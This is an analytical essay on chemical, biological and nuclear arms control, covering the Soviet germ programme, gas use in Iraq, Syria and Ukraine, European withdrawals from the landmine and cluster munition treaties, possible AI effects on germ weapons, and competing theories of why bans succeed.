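A few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, its leaders approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme, and they went ahead with it in secret. The country already had thousands of nuclear warheads, which made germ weapons unnecessary by the reasoning of the American officials who gave them up in 1969.

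### The Soviet germ programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from 1928. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a paper submitted to the US Congress, dates the decision to expand it to the end of 1971. It grew to 40 to 50 laboratories and factories, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to the defence, health and agriculture ministries, and others to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian only in name. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, gives the total staff as 65,000.

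Seven or eight standby Soviet factories could together have begun making thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. The American stockpile was measured in pounds, as General Wheeler told Nixon in 1969. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

The Soviet war plans for biological weapons are still secret. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) considered former Biopreparat scientists the best available witnesses. They lacked the clearance to see the plans but had picked up ideas from military colleagues. Most of the uses he pieced together were for wars in which nuclear weapons had already been used. Germs might infect the survivors of a nuclear exchange, and crop and animal diseases might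 ruin their food supply, so that the Soviet Union would recover faster than its enemies. In a more limited war, incapacitating germs might disable the defenders of ports and airfields while leaving the facilities intact. Many of the scientists thought the target was China, which had a far larger population and had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969.

According to Leitenberg, the Soviet military had sprayers and small bombs to deliver germ weapons from medium-range aircraft, which could not reach the United States apart from Alaska. He found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles. Europe and China were therefore the realistic targets.

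Nixon's advisers could think of very little that biological weapons would add once nuclear weapons were in use. Soviet planners, if the scientists were right, considered which side would recover first after a nuclear war and concluded that biological weapons would be useful.

One explanation for the Soviet decision is that Moscow did not believe the American programme had ended. It had some reason for doubt, because from 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and germ research. After November 1969 a double agent passed on messages that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and that it stopped by the middle of that year. A Soviet delegation toured former American germ laboratories in August 1972 and complained that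 the visit was superficial. Wampler also mentions the CIA's leftover stock, but the Senate revealed it only in 1975, too late to explain a decision made in 1971.

Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the false messages had not affected the decision. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the United States had disarmed, although the KGB told the programme's scientists the opposite. Suspicion probably mattered more for justifying the programme to the people who worked in it than for starting it.

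Zilinskas gives more weight to lobbying by biologists. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering. According to a story that may be apocryphal, he said the party would sooner pay for one weapon than for ten medicines. The generals were used to acquiring any military technology the West developed and had little reason to object. In Washington, Matthew Meselson had explained to Kissinger why germs were a poor weapon for the United States, but there is no sign that anyone made a similar case to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader.

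The treaty may also have made biological weapons more attractive. As Zilinskas reconstructs it, part of the military case for them was that enemies could not defend themselves against weapons they did not know about. A ban that persuades other countries to relax their defenses makes cheating more rewarding, at least for a state that plans to use the weapons. But keeping the arsenal secret meant it could not deter anyone.

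Gorbachev agreed to deep cuts in chemical weapons in 1990 while keeping the biological weapons programme hidden. The General Staff seems to have cared less about chemical weapons. General Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet strategist quoted by Zilinskas, said that they had "lost their significance" once nuclear weapons arrived, and that the Soviet Union kept them mainly to avoid conceding superiority to the United States. American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the biological programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he denied it.

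Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and promised to close it, but he left the officers who had run it in their jobs. Russia agreed that year to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but the visits never took place, and three of those laboratories remain closed to outsiders. Vladimir Putin's government has since denied that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme. Nobody outside Russia can say for certain whether the whole programme has stopped.

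### Gas against enemies who could not answer

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was soon on the defensive against a country with about three times as many people. Poor Toulabi (2021) notes in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* that Iraq used massive amounts of gas to turn back the "human wave" attacks of Iranian infantry. Both countries belonged to the Geneva Protocol, which forbade Iraq to use gas first. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used against Iranian troops, but the Security Council imposed no penalty. Gas had lost much of its use between the superpowers because each could protect its troops and retaliate in kind. It was still useful to Iraq because Iranian soldiers had little protection and Iran could not retaliate on the same scale.

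In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into rebel-held suburbs of Damascus, killing hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and over the next year it handed over about 1,300 tons of chemicals for destruction.

The attacks continued after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. From 2014 government helicopters dropped chlorine, which the convention lets members keep for industry but not use as a weapon. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, so the government had either hidden some of its stock or made more. OPCW investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks.

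The government gave up the large stock it had built to deter Israel because by 2013 that stock risked provoking an American attack. Small amounts of gas were still useful for driving fighters and civilians out of towns that the army was struggling to retake. Poor Toulabi describes research on "regime security", which holds that governments may use gas against their own people because rebels can rarely retaliate with gas. Civil war is therefore one of the few settings in which gas keeps much of the value it had in 1915.

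### The Arab states and Israel's bomb

Syria and Egypt long defended their gas as an answer to Israel's nuclear weapons. Dowty (2001), in *Making "No First Use" Work*, reports that they and other Arab states refused to sign or ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention until Israel joined the NPT. Israel would not ratify the convention until the Arab states joined it. In 1989 Egypt's foreign minister said it "would not be logical" to allow some countries in the region an uninspected nuclear option while demanding a total ban on chemical weapons. The Arab League offered a draft treaty to rid the Middle East of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together.

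Dowty saw this as a serious military position as well as a complaint about fairness. He thought such states would rather have nuclear weapons, and that with them they might give up their gas as readily as most nuclear powers had. Until then, gas was the best counter available to them.

The linkage has weakened since he wrote. Every Arab League member except Egypt has now joined the chemical convention, although Israel still has not joined the NPT. But the Arab states known to have had large chemical programmes mostly gave them up under pressure. Iraq lost its weapons to UN inspectors after the 1991 war, Libya traded its programme for an end to sanctions, and Syria was facing air strikes. None of them said it had found a better way to deter Israel. Either gas had never been worth much against a nuclear power, or the United States had become the greater danger, or both.

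### Is gas a poor man's atomic bomb?

Dowty assumed that states that cannot get nuclear weapons settle for chemical or biological weapons. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested this with data on weapons programmes around the world from 1945 to 2000. They counted 33 states that sought chemical weapons and 31 that possessed them. The figures for biological weapons were 16 and 11.

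Horowitz and Narang used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state that has not yet started seeking a weapon will start in a given year. The results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a factor doubles that chance, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it halves it. They also ran versions that allowed for other influences, such as a country's wealth, land borders, membership of the treaties and whether it had a nuclear-armed ally.

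Horowitz and Narang found that states seeking one type of weapon, whether nuclear, chemical or biological, were more likely to seek another. In the simplest version of their analysis, a state seeking chemical weapons was about 20 times as likely to start seeking nuclear weapons as one that was not. But having nuclear weapons cut the estimated chance of starting a chemical or biological programme almost to zero. The two concluded that states lose interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear ones, and sometimes give up those they already hold.

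Poor Toulabi reran the study and rejected this conclusion. Some of his objections concern the data. Horowitz and Narang had listed Afghanistan as seeking chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, for example, although one of their two sources thought it highly unlikely that the Afghan government had any real capability. They had relied heavily on American government allegations, many of which he considers vague or inflated. (The same doubt applies to Dowty's figure of about 20 chemical states, which came from American intelligence.)

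He also found a flaw in the reasoning. All the nuclear states in the data that had chemical weapons had them before they got the bomb. They could not start a programme they already had, so the model recorded no new starts and gave a ratio near zero. It would have done so whether or not nuclear weapons had reduced their interest in chemical weapons.

Using his own, shorter list of programmes, Poor Toulabi got a ratio of about 2.4 for the effect of nuclear possession on seeking chemical weapons, and 0.8 for biological weapons. Neither differed significantly from 1, which would mean no effect. He called this strong evidence against the "poor man's atomic bomb" idea, but it is weaker than that because the margin of error around the 2.4 runs from roughly 0.6 to 9. The data are therefore compatible with a sizeable fall in interest in chemical weapons as well as a large rise. There have been too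 few nuclear states for this kind of test to be very informative.

His case histories are more informative. Many nuclear states kept chemical or biological weapons for years after they got the bomb, because they wanted the two kinds of weapon for different purposes. When states began chemical or biological programmes for national security, the rival more often had such weapons itself, or stronger conventional forces, and was rarely a nuclear power. Iraq's use of gas on Iranian infantry fits this pattern better than the idea that chemical weapons are a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb.

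Poor Toulabi also found that members of the chemical convention were about 90 percent less likely than other states to start a chemical programme, and members of the biological convention about 80 percent less likely to start a biological one. The treaties may restrain their members, but states that don't want a weapon are also the most likely to join a treaty against it, and the two explanations are hard to separate with this model.

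### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2017, and there is no public evidence that it has used nerve gas on the battlefield in Ukraine. Most of the accusations concern milder chemicals. Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* reports that Ukraine has documented more than 12,500 incidents involving Russian munitions with hazardous chemicals. The Arms Control Association described evidence in which 82 percent of the munitions were hand grenades containing riot control agents, which include CS, a common tear gas. The chemical convention allows police to use CS but bans its use as a method of warfare.

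Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW that Russian drones often deliver the grenades, and that the aim is to force soldiers out of their shelters. Ordinary weapons can then reach them in the open. Because explosives work poorly against soldiers in a good dugout, the gas is useful even if it kills no one.

The OPCW has confirmed part of this account. It published its first report on samples from the front in November 2024, after Ukraine asked for help (OPCW 2024), and two more in 2025. For the second report, laboratories found CS or related compounds in all the grenades collected from dugouts, and in soil and plants where grenades had lain (OPCW 2025). None of the reports established who had used the grenades. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the secretariat as saying that its task was only to determine whether the grenades were on the front line.

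Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons, as The Sun Malaysia (2025) noted when the third report came out. But in May 2023 a Russian battalion commander claimed to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. His claim and the volume of Ukrainian records make it very likely that Russian forces have used tear gas, though the scale is uncertain.

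Britain and the United States also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. This would be a more serious breach, since chloropicrin can fill the lungs with fluid. The OPCW has confirmed only CS in its three reports.

The chemical ban thus seems to have held for the 40,000 tons of lethal gas that Russia no longer had much use for, but not for a cheap irritant that helps in trench warfare. American commanders made a similar distinction in the 1990s, when they accepted giving up nerve gas but argued over tear gas, though they did so openly and before ratification.

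### Leaving the landmine and cluster munition treaties

Some European governments have recently left equally total bans on other weapons and explained why. The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids its members to use, make or keep antipersonnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or near them. Its supporters argued that mines killed civilians for decades after a war and had little military value. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross reviewed 26 conflicts and found that mines had rarely affected the outcome. The United States, Russia and China never joined. At the time, the United States stayed out mainly because it wanted mines to help defend South Korea. Britain and France, which had no hostile neighbour on land, joined.

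In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the convention. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland followed in April. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the three Baltic states, January 2026 for Finland and February 2026 for Poland. Ukraine announced in mid-2025 that it was suspending the convention, but the convention does not provide for suspension, and a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends.

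Finland's case is the clearest. It joined the ban on anti-personnel mines in 2012, destroyed about a million of them and set aside money for replacement weapons. Then Russia, which had never accepted the ban, invaded Ukraine and laid some of the densest minefields in the world. Those minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Finland has a long border with Russia and a small population, and its government decided that the replacement weapons were not enough.

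Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It was the first member to withdraw, and its withdrawal took effect in March 2025. The government argued that these weapons work well against spread-out forces, that Russia was using them, and that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it will do without. The other four had never joined that treaty, and neither had the United States, which had been sending cluster munitions to Ukraine since 2023.

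Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the Ottawa Convention and warned that withdrawals would weaken the stigma against mines. Still, the countries that left gave mainly military reasons, and they withdrew lawfully, with notice, rather than staying in and violating it.

### Could AI make germ weapons more useful?

The biological convention rests partly on the belief that germs are a poor weapon, and that belief could become outdated. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, thinks AI has not changed this. He was writing after American researchers had used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria, which had led to calls for an international agreement. In his view, germ weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, difficult to deploy and liable to infect the attacker. He argues that AI makes it easier to design more sophisticated ones but does not change the operational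 problems or the reasons not to use them.

Lewis overstates how rarely anyone has tried to use these weapons. He mentions only two small attacks, in a salad bar and a subway car, and leaves out Japan's use of germs in China in the 1930s and 1940s and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. But the Soviet record gives his main point some support. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of ordinary strains, not engineered ones, even though a very large workforce had spent almost two decades on genetic engineering.

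The strongest reply is that better design could solve some of the problems with using germs as weapons. Soviet scientists took up genetic engineering to make germs hardier and more useful to soldiers than natural strains. If AI shortened that work from decades to years, the old judgment that germs are unreliable might no longer hold. An attacker that developed a vaccine alongside the weapon could protect its own troops, which would remove one of the main reasons for restraint.

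Germs may also be useful outside open war. Bernstein, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction, Strategic Deterrence, and Great Power Competition*, suggest that Russia and China may see chemical and biological agents, including new ones, as important for a range of operations against the United States. Such attacks could be hard to trace and well suited to conflict short of open fighting. The paper predates the current generation of AI, and it describes what the two governments might think without showing that either had such a plan. But its argument avoids much of Lewis's objection, because the delay of several days before anyone falls ill, which is a serious fault in a battlefield weapon, is an advantage in a secret attack.

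Lewis is probably right about the uses that mattered most to Nixon's advisers. AI cannot control the wind, and it does not let a government advertise a germ arsenal without helping its enemies prepare. The greater danger is that AI will make germs more attractive for covert attacks, or to states that lack nuclear weapons and face a stronger enemy. Defenders can also use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. No government has said that AI has changed its opinion of germ weapons, but a government that had changed its mind would have good reason not to say so.

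### Who has to be able to do without the weapon?

If the great powers do not need a weapon, that may be enough to get an equal ban written. But the ban will hold only if its other members can also do without the weapon, even when their most likely enemy has it. Finland could manage without mines while a Russian attack seemed unlikely, but once an attack seemed possible, it did not help Finland that Britain and France had no need for mines.

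The five countries that left the landmine convention all stayed in the chemical weapons convention, although they face the same threat from Russia and agree that Russia is using banned chemicals in Ukraine. Their troops have masks, and their armies have better ways than gas to stop an invasion, so they would gain very little by responding with gas. Their choices fit military need well, but it may not be the whole reason, because gas also carries a stronger stigma than mines.

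This is also why the chemical ban has survived serious violations. Syria used gas for years while a member, and no other member is known to have gone back to making it in response. A ban can survive some cheating if the victims and their allies have other ways to respond. Iranian infantry in the 1980s had no other way to respond, and Iran began its own chemical programme during the war with Iraq.

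The Soviet case shows that a ban also depends on people inside the state, because the leader who signs it may not be the person who has to give the weapon up. By most accounts, Yeltsin wanted to end the germ programme, but the generals and scientists who ran it did not, and he left them in charge of closing it.

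## Do taboo and verification explain the bans better than utility?

Governments have tried to ban many weapons besides gas, germs and nuclear weapons, from the crossbow in the twelfth century to blinding lasers in 1995. Legal scholars who compare these attempts tend to conclude that a weapon's effectiveness matters most. Some political scientists argue instead that taboos keep governments from using even weapons that would help them, or that arms control depends mainly on verification, which is how parties check that others are obeying a treaty.

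### Models that put utility first

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, picked out six traits that affect whether states will accept rules on a weapon:

- effectiveness, or how well it helps an army defeat its enemy
- novelty
- deployment, meaning how widely armed forces have already adopted it
- medical compatibility, meaning whether ordinary field hospitals can treat the wounds
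- disruptiveness, or how far it threatens the existing balance of power
- notoriety, or how strongly the public dislikes it

Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness may matter most in whether it is banned. Flame weapons can reach soldiers deep inside a bunker, and they remain lawful against combatants despite the terrible burns they cause and long campaigns to outlaw them. Nuclear weapons can win a war, or at least their owners believe they can, and Watts describes the resistance to regulating them as perhaps the strongest yet. He thinks chemical and biological weapons never offered enough advantage to count as effective.

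His cases also suggest that powerful states cannot get rid of a weapon just because it threatens them. Watts reads a medieval church council's ban on the crossbow as an attempt to protect mounted nobles from common soldiers. Britain's navy had much to fear from submarines, but repeated efforts to ban them failed. Other users found both weapons too valuable to give up.

*The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof 2015) lists eight factors that bear on whether a total weapons ban succeeds. Four concern the weapon: whether it causes needless suffering, whether it inevitably harms civilians, whether it is ineffective, and whether something else can do its job. The others are a clear and narrow text, earlier rules to build on, public concern, and commitment from enough states, including those that own the weapon. Crootof found that claims about needless suffering make little difference, because campaigners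 make them about almost every weapon. In most failed bans, the weapon was extremely effective and nothing else at the time could do the same job. For example, states were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons, but much less willing to ban bombing once they had aeroplanes.

The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently shows how much having a substitute helps a ban hold. No party has ever violated it, according to Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. Armies gave up very little, because they can still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily or even to kill him. Crootof calls the distinction between the banned and permitted uses "morally bizarre".

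Crootof accepts that effective weapons can sometimes be banned, and her main example is gas. She writes that gas has proved useful in many situations, yet the ban on it is one of the more successful weapons bans.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, built on both lists and reduced them to two questions: whether states want a limit (desirability) and whether it can work (feasibility). Desirability depends on the weapon's military value set against its "perceived horribleness". Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how many states must agree. Simple rules such as "no gas" have lasted better than rules that allowed submarines or bombers to attack some targets but not others.

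Scharre and Lamberth also rank military value first, but they warn against relying on it alone. They argue that if nothing else mattered, far more states would use gas, even just to force the enemy to wear masks. Yet most armies have done without it, partly because of the suffering it causes and partly because they fear the enemy would retaliate with gas.

These models are useful checklists but weak tests of the utility explanation. The factors in all three were chosen after it was known which bans had succeeded, and a model with enough factors can fit almost any result. Crootof does not say how much weight each of her factors deserves, and the last one, commitment by states, is close to what we want to explain. Watts concedes that politics, timing and even personalities may outweigh anything about the weapon itself.

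### The taboo on use

In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Price and Tannenwald start with wars in which a government had gas or nuclear weapons and little reason to fear retaliation in kind, but still did not use them. For gas, they list the Spanish Civil War, the Korean and Vietnam wars, France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. They add the Pacific in the Second World War, where gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels.

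For nuclear weapons, supporters of the taboo explanation point to the first decade after 1945. The United States had a near-monopoly and worried about its conventional weakness, but it did not use the bomb in Korea, in the Berlin crisis or to save the French at Dien Bien Phu. It also effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991, although a small one might have worked well on a desert battlefield.

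The list for gas is less clear-cut than it looks. American troops used a lot of tear gas in Vietnam, some of it in tunnels, and Egypt used poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s. The United States also accused the Soviet Union of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan, a charge that was never settled. But enough clear cases remain to show that fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation.

Price and Tannenwald think fear of retaliation itself needs explaining, because governments in the Second World War sank merchant ships and burned cities knowing that the enemy could do the same to them. They argue that governments dreaded gas more because decades of treaties and speeches had set it apart as a weapon that a civilised country might decline to use. In their view, law and public disgust also help explain why armies were not ready for gas warfare, a point historians often raise, because they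 had kept gas from becoming a normal weapon.

They reject the idea that the taboo arose because gas was useless. Military staffs rated it highly on many occasions, and the argument about its value was never settled. The American papers on gas from 1969 to 1989 support this.

Tannenwald argues that the stigma against nuclear weapons developed after Hiroshima. Most Americans approved of that bombing, which did less damage than the firebombing of Tokyo a few months earlier. The stigma began with hydrogen bombs so large that no military target seemed to justify them, then spread to every nuclear weapon, including small battlefield ones, regardless of their usefulness. She and Price accept that luck, shortages of bombs and deterrence all helped keep nuclear weapons from being used again, but they argue that American leaders also came to see the bomb as disproportionate and at odds with the kind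 of country they thought they led.

A taboo can survive violations. Price (2013) argued that the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 was strengthening the norm against gas, because both sides in the war denied using it and foreign governments condemned the attack. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he added that people had grown used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. The longer gas went unused, the more people felt that nobody should ever use it. The denials are good evidence that governments knew the stigma would hurt them, but not that it would stop them from using gas. The Syrian government went on to drop chlorine for years.

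The taboo theory explains the treaties less well. Price and Tannenwald sought to explain why governments do not *use* certain weapons, but the two conventions also forbid owning them. There has been a strong taboo on using nuclear weapons since the 1950s, yet their owners built tens of thousands of them during the same decades. If a taboo on use were enough to produce a ban on owning them too, nuclear weapons should have had one long ago. Officials also hardly mentioned morality when the United States gave up germ weapons.

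A defender of the taboo theory could reply that the taboo had already made biological weapons less useful by 1969. One argument against incapacitating germs in that year's options paper was that most allies would consider their first use illegal. A weapon that allies will not tolerate is less useful, and an army that never expects permission to use a weapon will not train much with it. This seems right, so part of what officials called low utility may have been a result of stigma. But the stigma on gas was at least as strong, and the Joint Chiefs still fought to keep gas weapons.

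In the 1990s Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, compared three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to restrict before the Second World War: gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributed this to military culture, meaning each service's settled beliefs about how to fight. Britain's air force had built its identity around long-range bombing, and Germany's submarine service around attacking trade, but neither country's army was keen on gas, which did not suit the kind of war it wanted to fight.

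An explanation based on military culture is partly one based on utility, since culture shapes whether a service thinks a weapon is worth having. Culture also helps explain why Soviet generals accepted germ weapons that American generals barely defended. But it explains what soldiers want better than which treaties governments sign. In 1989, for example, the Pentagon wanted new gas shells, but the president overruled it.

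### What inspectors might see

Utility and taboo both concern how much a government wants a weapon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments often fail to agree on limits that would benefit them both because they refuse inspections that would reveal too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack it. The more common explanation is that each government fears the other will cheat, but inspections could prove that neither is cheating.

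The model has one state that might arm and another that wants to stop it. Suppose that a secret effort to build the weapon succeeds with probability λ in a given period, and that everyone learns of it if it does. If the effort fails, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. The chance that cheating is discovered is then λ + τ(1 − λ). Ignoring the small discount for future gains, the state complies if this chance times its loss from the deal collapsing is at least the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming. Better monitoring raises τ and makes compliance more likely. But if monitoring also exposes military secrets, the other side may be tempted to attack, and past some point the monitored state is safer with no deal.

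This leaves three possible outcomes. If spies and satellites can verify compliance, states can agree on limits without inspections. If they cannot, an agreement needs inspectors, and it is possible only where inspectors can learn enough about the banned weapon without learning too much about everything else. Where inspectors cannot do this, states reach no agreement.

The model implies that a weapon's usefulness alone need not prevent a ban. If inspections revealed no other secrets, states could watch each other closely enough to notice cheating at once. Neither side could then gain by cheating, and both would save the cost of an arms race, so a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

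The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 support this view. They limited battleships, among the most prized weapons of the time, while talks on air and land forces failed. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so no great power needed inspectors to count them. It was much harder to tell bombers from airliners or soldiers from conscripts. Britain resisted inspections on land partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had in store, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise of help against Germany.

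Iraq after 1991 shows the same problem at its worst. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and interview members of his Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also guarded him. Saddam had reason to fear the inspectors, because the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while it was trying to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

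The theory also explains the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The two sides settled for narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

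The INF Treaty banned a weapon that both American and Soviet forces valued, and it bound both countries equally, though it covered only those two. Verification explains well why they agreed in 1987 and not in 1983. But both kept long-range missiles, and missiles on aircraft and ships, that could hit many of the same targets. The naval treaties reduced fleets without abolishing them, and they allowed Britain and the United States more battleships than Japan. Good verification did not persuade a great power in either case to give up a capability it could not replace by other means.

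Later research has applied this reasoning to dual-use technology. Cheating is harder to spot when the military version looks like the civilian one, and inspections risk exposing more when the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy. Battleships were easy to recognise. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to visit the plant, but nuclear plants are few and separate from other military activities, so governments could let inspectors in without showing them much else. Modern biotechnology is difficult on both counts, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory and similar equipment is used throughout medicine and industry.

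If ease of verification determined which weapons were banned, nuclear weapons should have been easier to ban than biological weapons. The NPT relies on regular inspections, and it has caught or slowed several countries that tried to cheat. Yet the great powers banned biological weapons for everyone and nuclear weapons only for others. The comparison is slightly unfair, because proving that a country has no secret bomb programme is easier than proving that a country with thousands of warheads has given up every one. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. Still, the bans do not follow ease of verification.

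### One convention with inspectors and one without

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have been supposed to exchange yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and defence programmes, but nobody checks the reports and many members do not send them. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and might expose its defensive research and its companies' trade secrets. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

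The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the most intrusive arms treaties in force. Members declare their weapons and many of their industrial plants. An annex groups the most important chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Inspectors from the OPCW watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and they still routinely visit factories. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site on short notice, though no member is known to have done so. The host of such an inspection may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets.

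The biological convention is an equal ban without inspectors, so reliable inspections cannot be a condition for such a ban. American officials accepted it because the United States had already given up its own germ weapons and they did not think a cheat could gain much. The model can accommodate this, because a state that expects little harm from cheating needs little monitoring. But then the low value of germ weapons explains why the treaty could do without inspectors, and verification becomes a supporting part of the utility explanation.

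Verification does better at explaining what happened afterwards. The Soviet Union valued germ weapons more than the Americans assumed, and because nobody was inspecting, it cheated on a huge scale. With chemical weapons, Washington still cared about the Soviet stockpile and would not sign a ban without inspections, which Moscow accepted in principle only in 1987. Russia later destroyed its declared stockpile in front of inspectors, which is hard to imagine happening under the rules of the biological convention.

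Inspections have not stopped small violations. In March 2018, about five months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Inspectors who visit declared sites will not find a few grams in an undeclared laboratory. They are much more likely to notice the factories, depots and training that an army would need to fight with gas, and detecting those may be all that a treaty between great powers requires.

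### How the explanations fit together

A simple inequality shows where utility, taboo and verification each enter a government's decision. Suppose a state accepts an equal ban if

qD + H > V(1 − s)

The right side is what the state loses by joining the ban. V is the weapon's value to the state, and s is the share of that value a substitute could supply, so V(1 − s) is the weapon's military utility. The left side is what the state gains. D is the benefit if its rivals also lack the weapon, q is the chance that they comply, and H is the moral and political gain from joining.

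The values below are invented. They show how the argument is built and are not evidence for it.

| Case | V | s | D | q | H | Gain: qD + H | Loss: V(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germs, 1969 | 10 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Gas, 1969 | 20 | 0.3 | 12 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Gas, 1991 | 20 | 0.9 | 12 | 0.8 | 3 | 12.6 | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons | 100 | 0.1 | 80 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

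For gas in 1969, the gain is 0.5 × 12 + 2 = 8 and the loss is 20 × 0.7 = 14, so the state refuses a ban. By 1991 the loss has fallen to 20 × 0.1 = 2 and the state accepts. It also accepts a ban on biological weapons but refuses one on nuclear weapons.

Each theory concerns a different part of the inequality. In the utility explanation, V and s determine the outcome. Verification affects q, because good inspections make rivals more likely to obey. Taboo mainly affects H, because states get credit for joining a ban on a hated weapon and blame for staying out. Military culture affects V, or at least the V that generals report to their government.

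With these numbers, the change in the substitute decides whether the state gives up gas. If s alone rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the state accepts the ban, because it gains 8 and loses 2. If q and H rise to their 1991 values and s stays at 0.3, the state still refuses, because it gains 12.6 and loses 14. A small adjustment would reverse that refusal. If s had been 0.4 all along, the loss would have been 12, and better inspections with a little more moral credit would have been enough. Since the arithmetic is consistent with several explanations, the claim that substitutes ended the gas arsenals needs evidence from the files.

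In the nuclear row, if verification were perfect and q rose to 1, the gain would be 80 + 10 = 90, equal to the loss. A great power could then be close to giving up a weapon it valued enormously, because its rivals would be giving up theirs. The inequality therefore does not imply the strong form of the utility claim, that great powers never accept an equal ban on a weapon they value highly. For that to follow, q and H must also never rise high enough in practice. That may well be true of nuclear weapons so far, but it depends on verification and politics as well as on the weapon.

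The inequality also counts a rival's cheating only as a missed benefit, though it could be disastrous for a state that had disarmed. Including that danger would make verification matter more, especially for nuclear weapons. The inequality also omits the option of an unequal treaty, which the five nuclear powers preferred to an equal one. Finally, it treats its terms as independent, but they affect each other. With gas, the prospect of Soviet disarmament and the hostility of allies both lowered V.

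### Useless, or useless because it was banned?

Watts and Crootof published their lists in the same year but disagreed about gas. Watts argued that states banned it partly because it had never been very effective, while Crootof argued that they banned it even though it had proved useful. Their disagreement over the same weapon and treaty raises the suspicion that scholars sometimes judge a weapon's usefulness by whether it was banned. In that case the utility explanation would be circular, because no ban could ever count against it.

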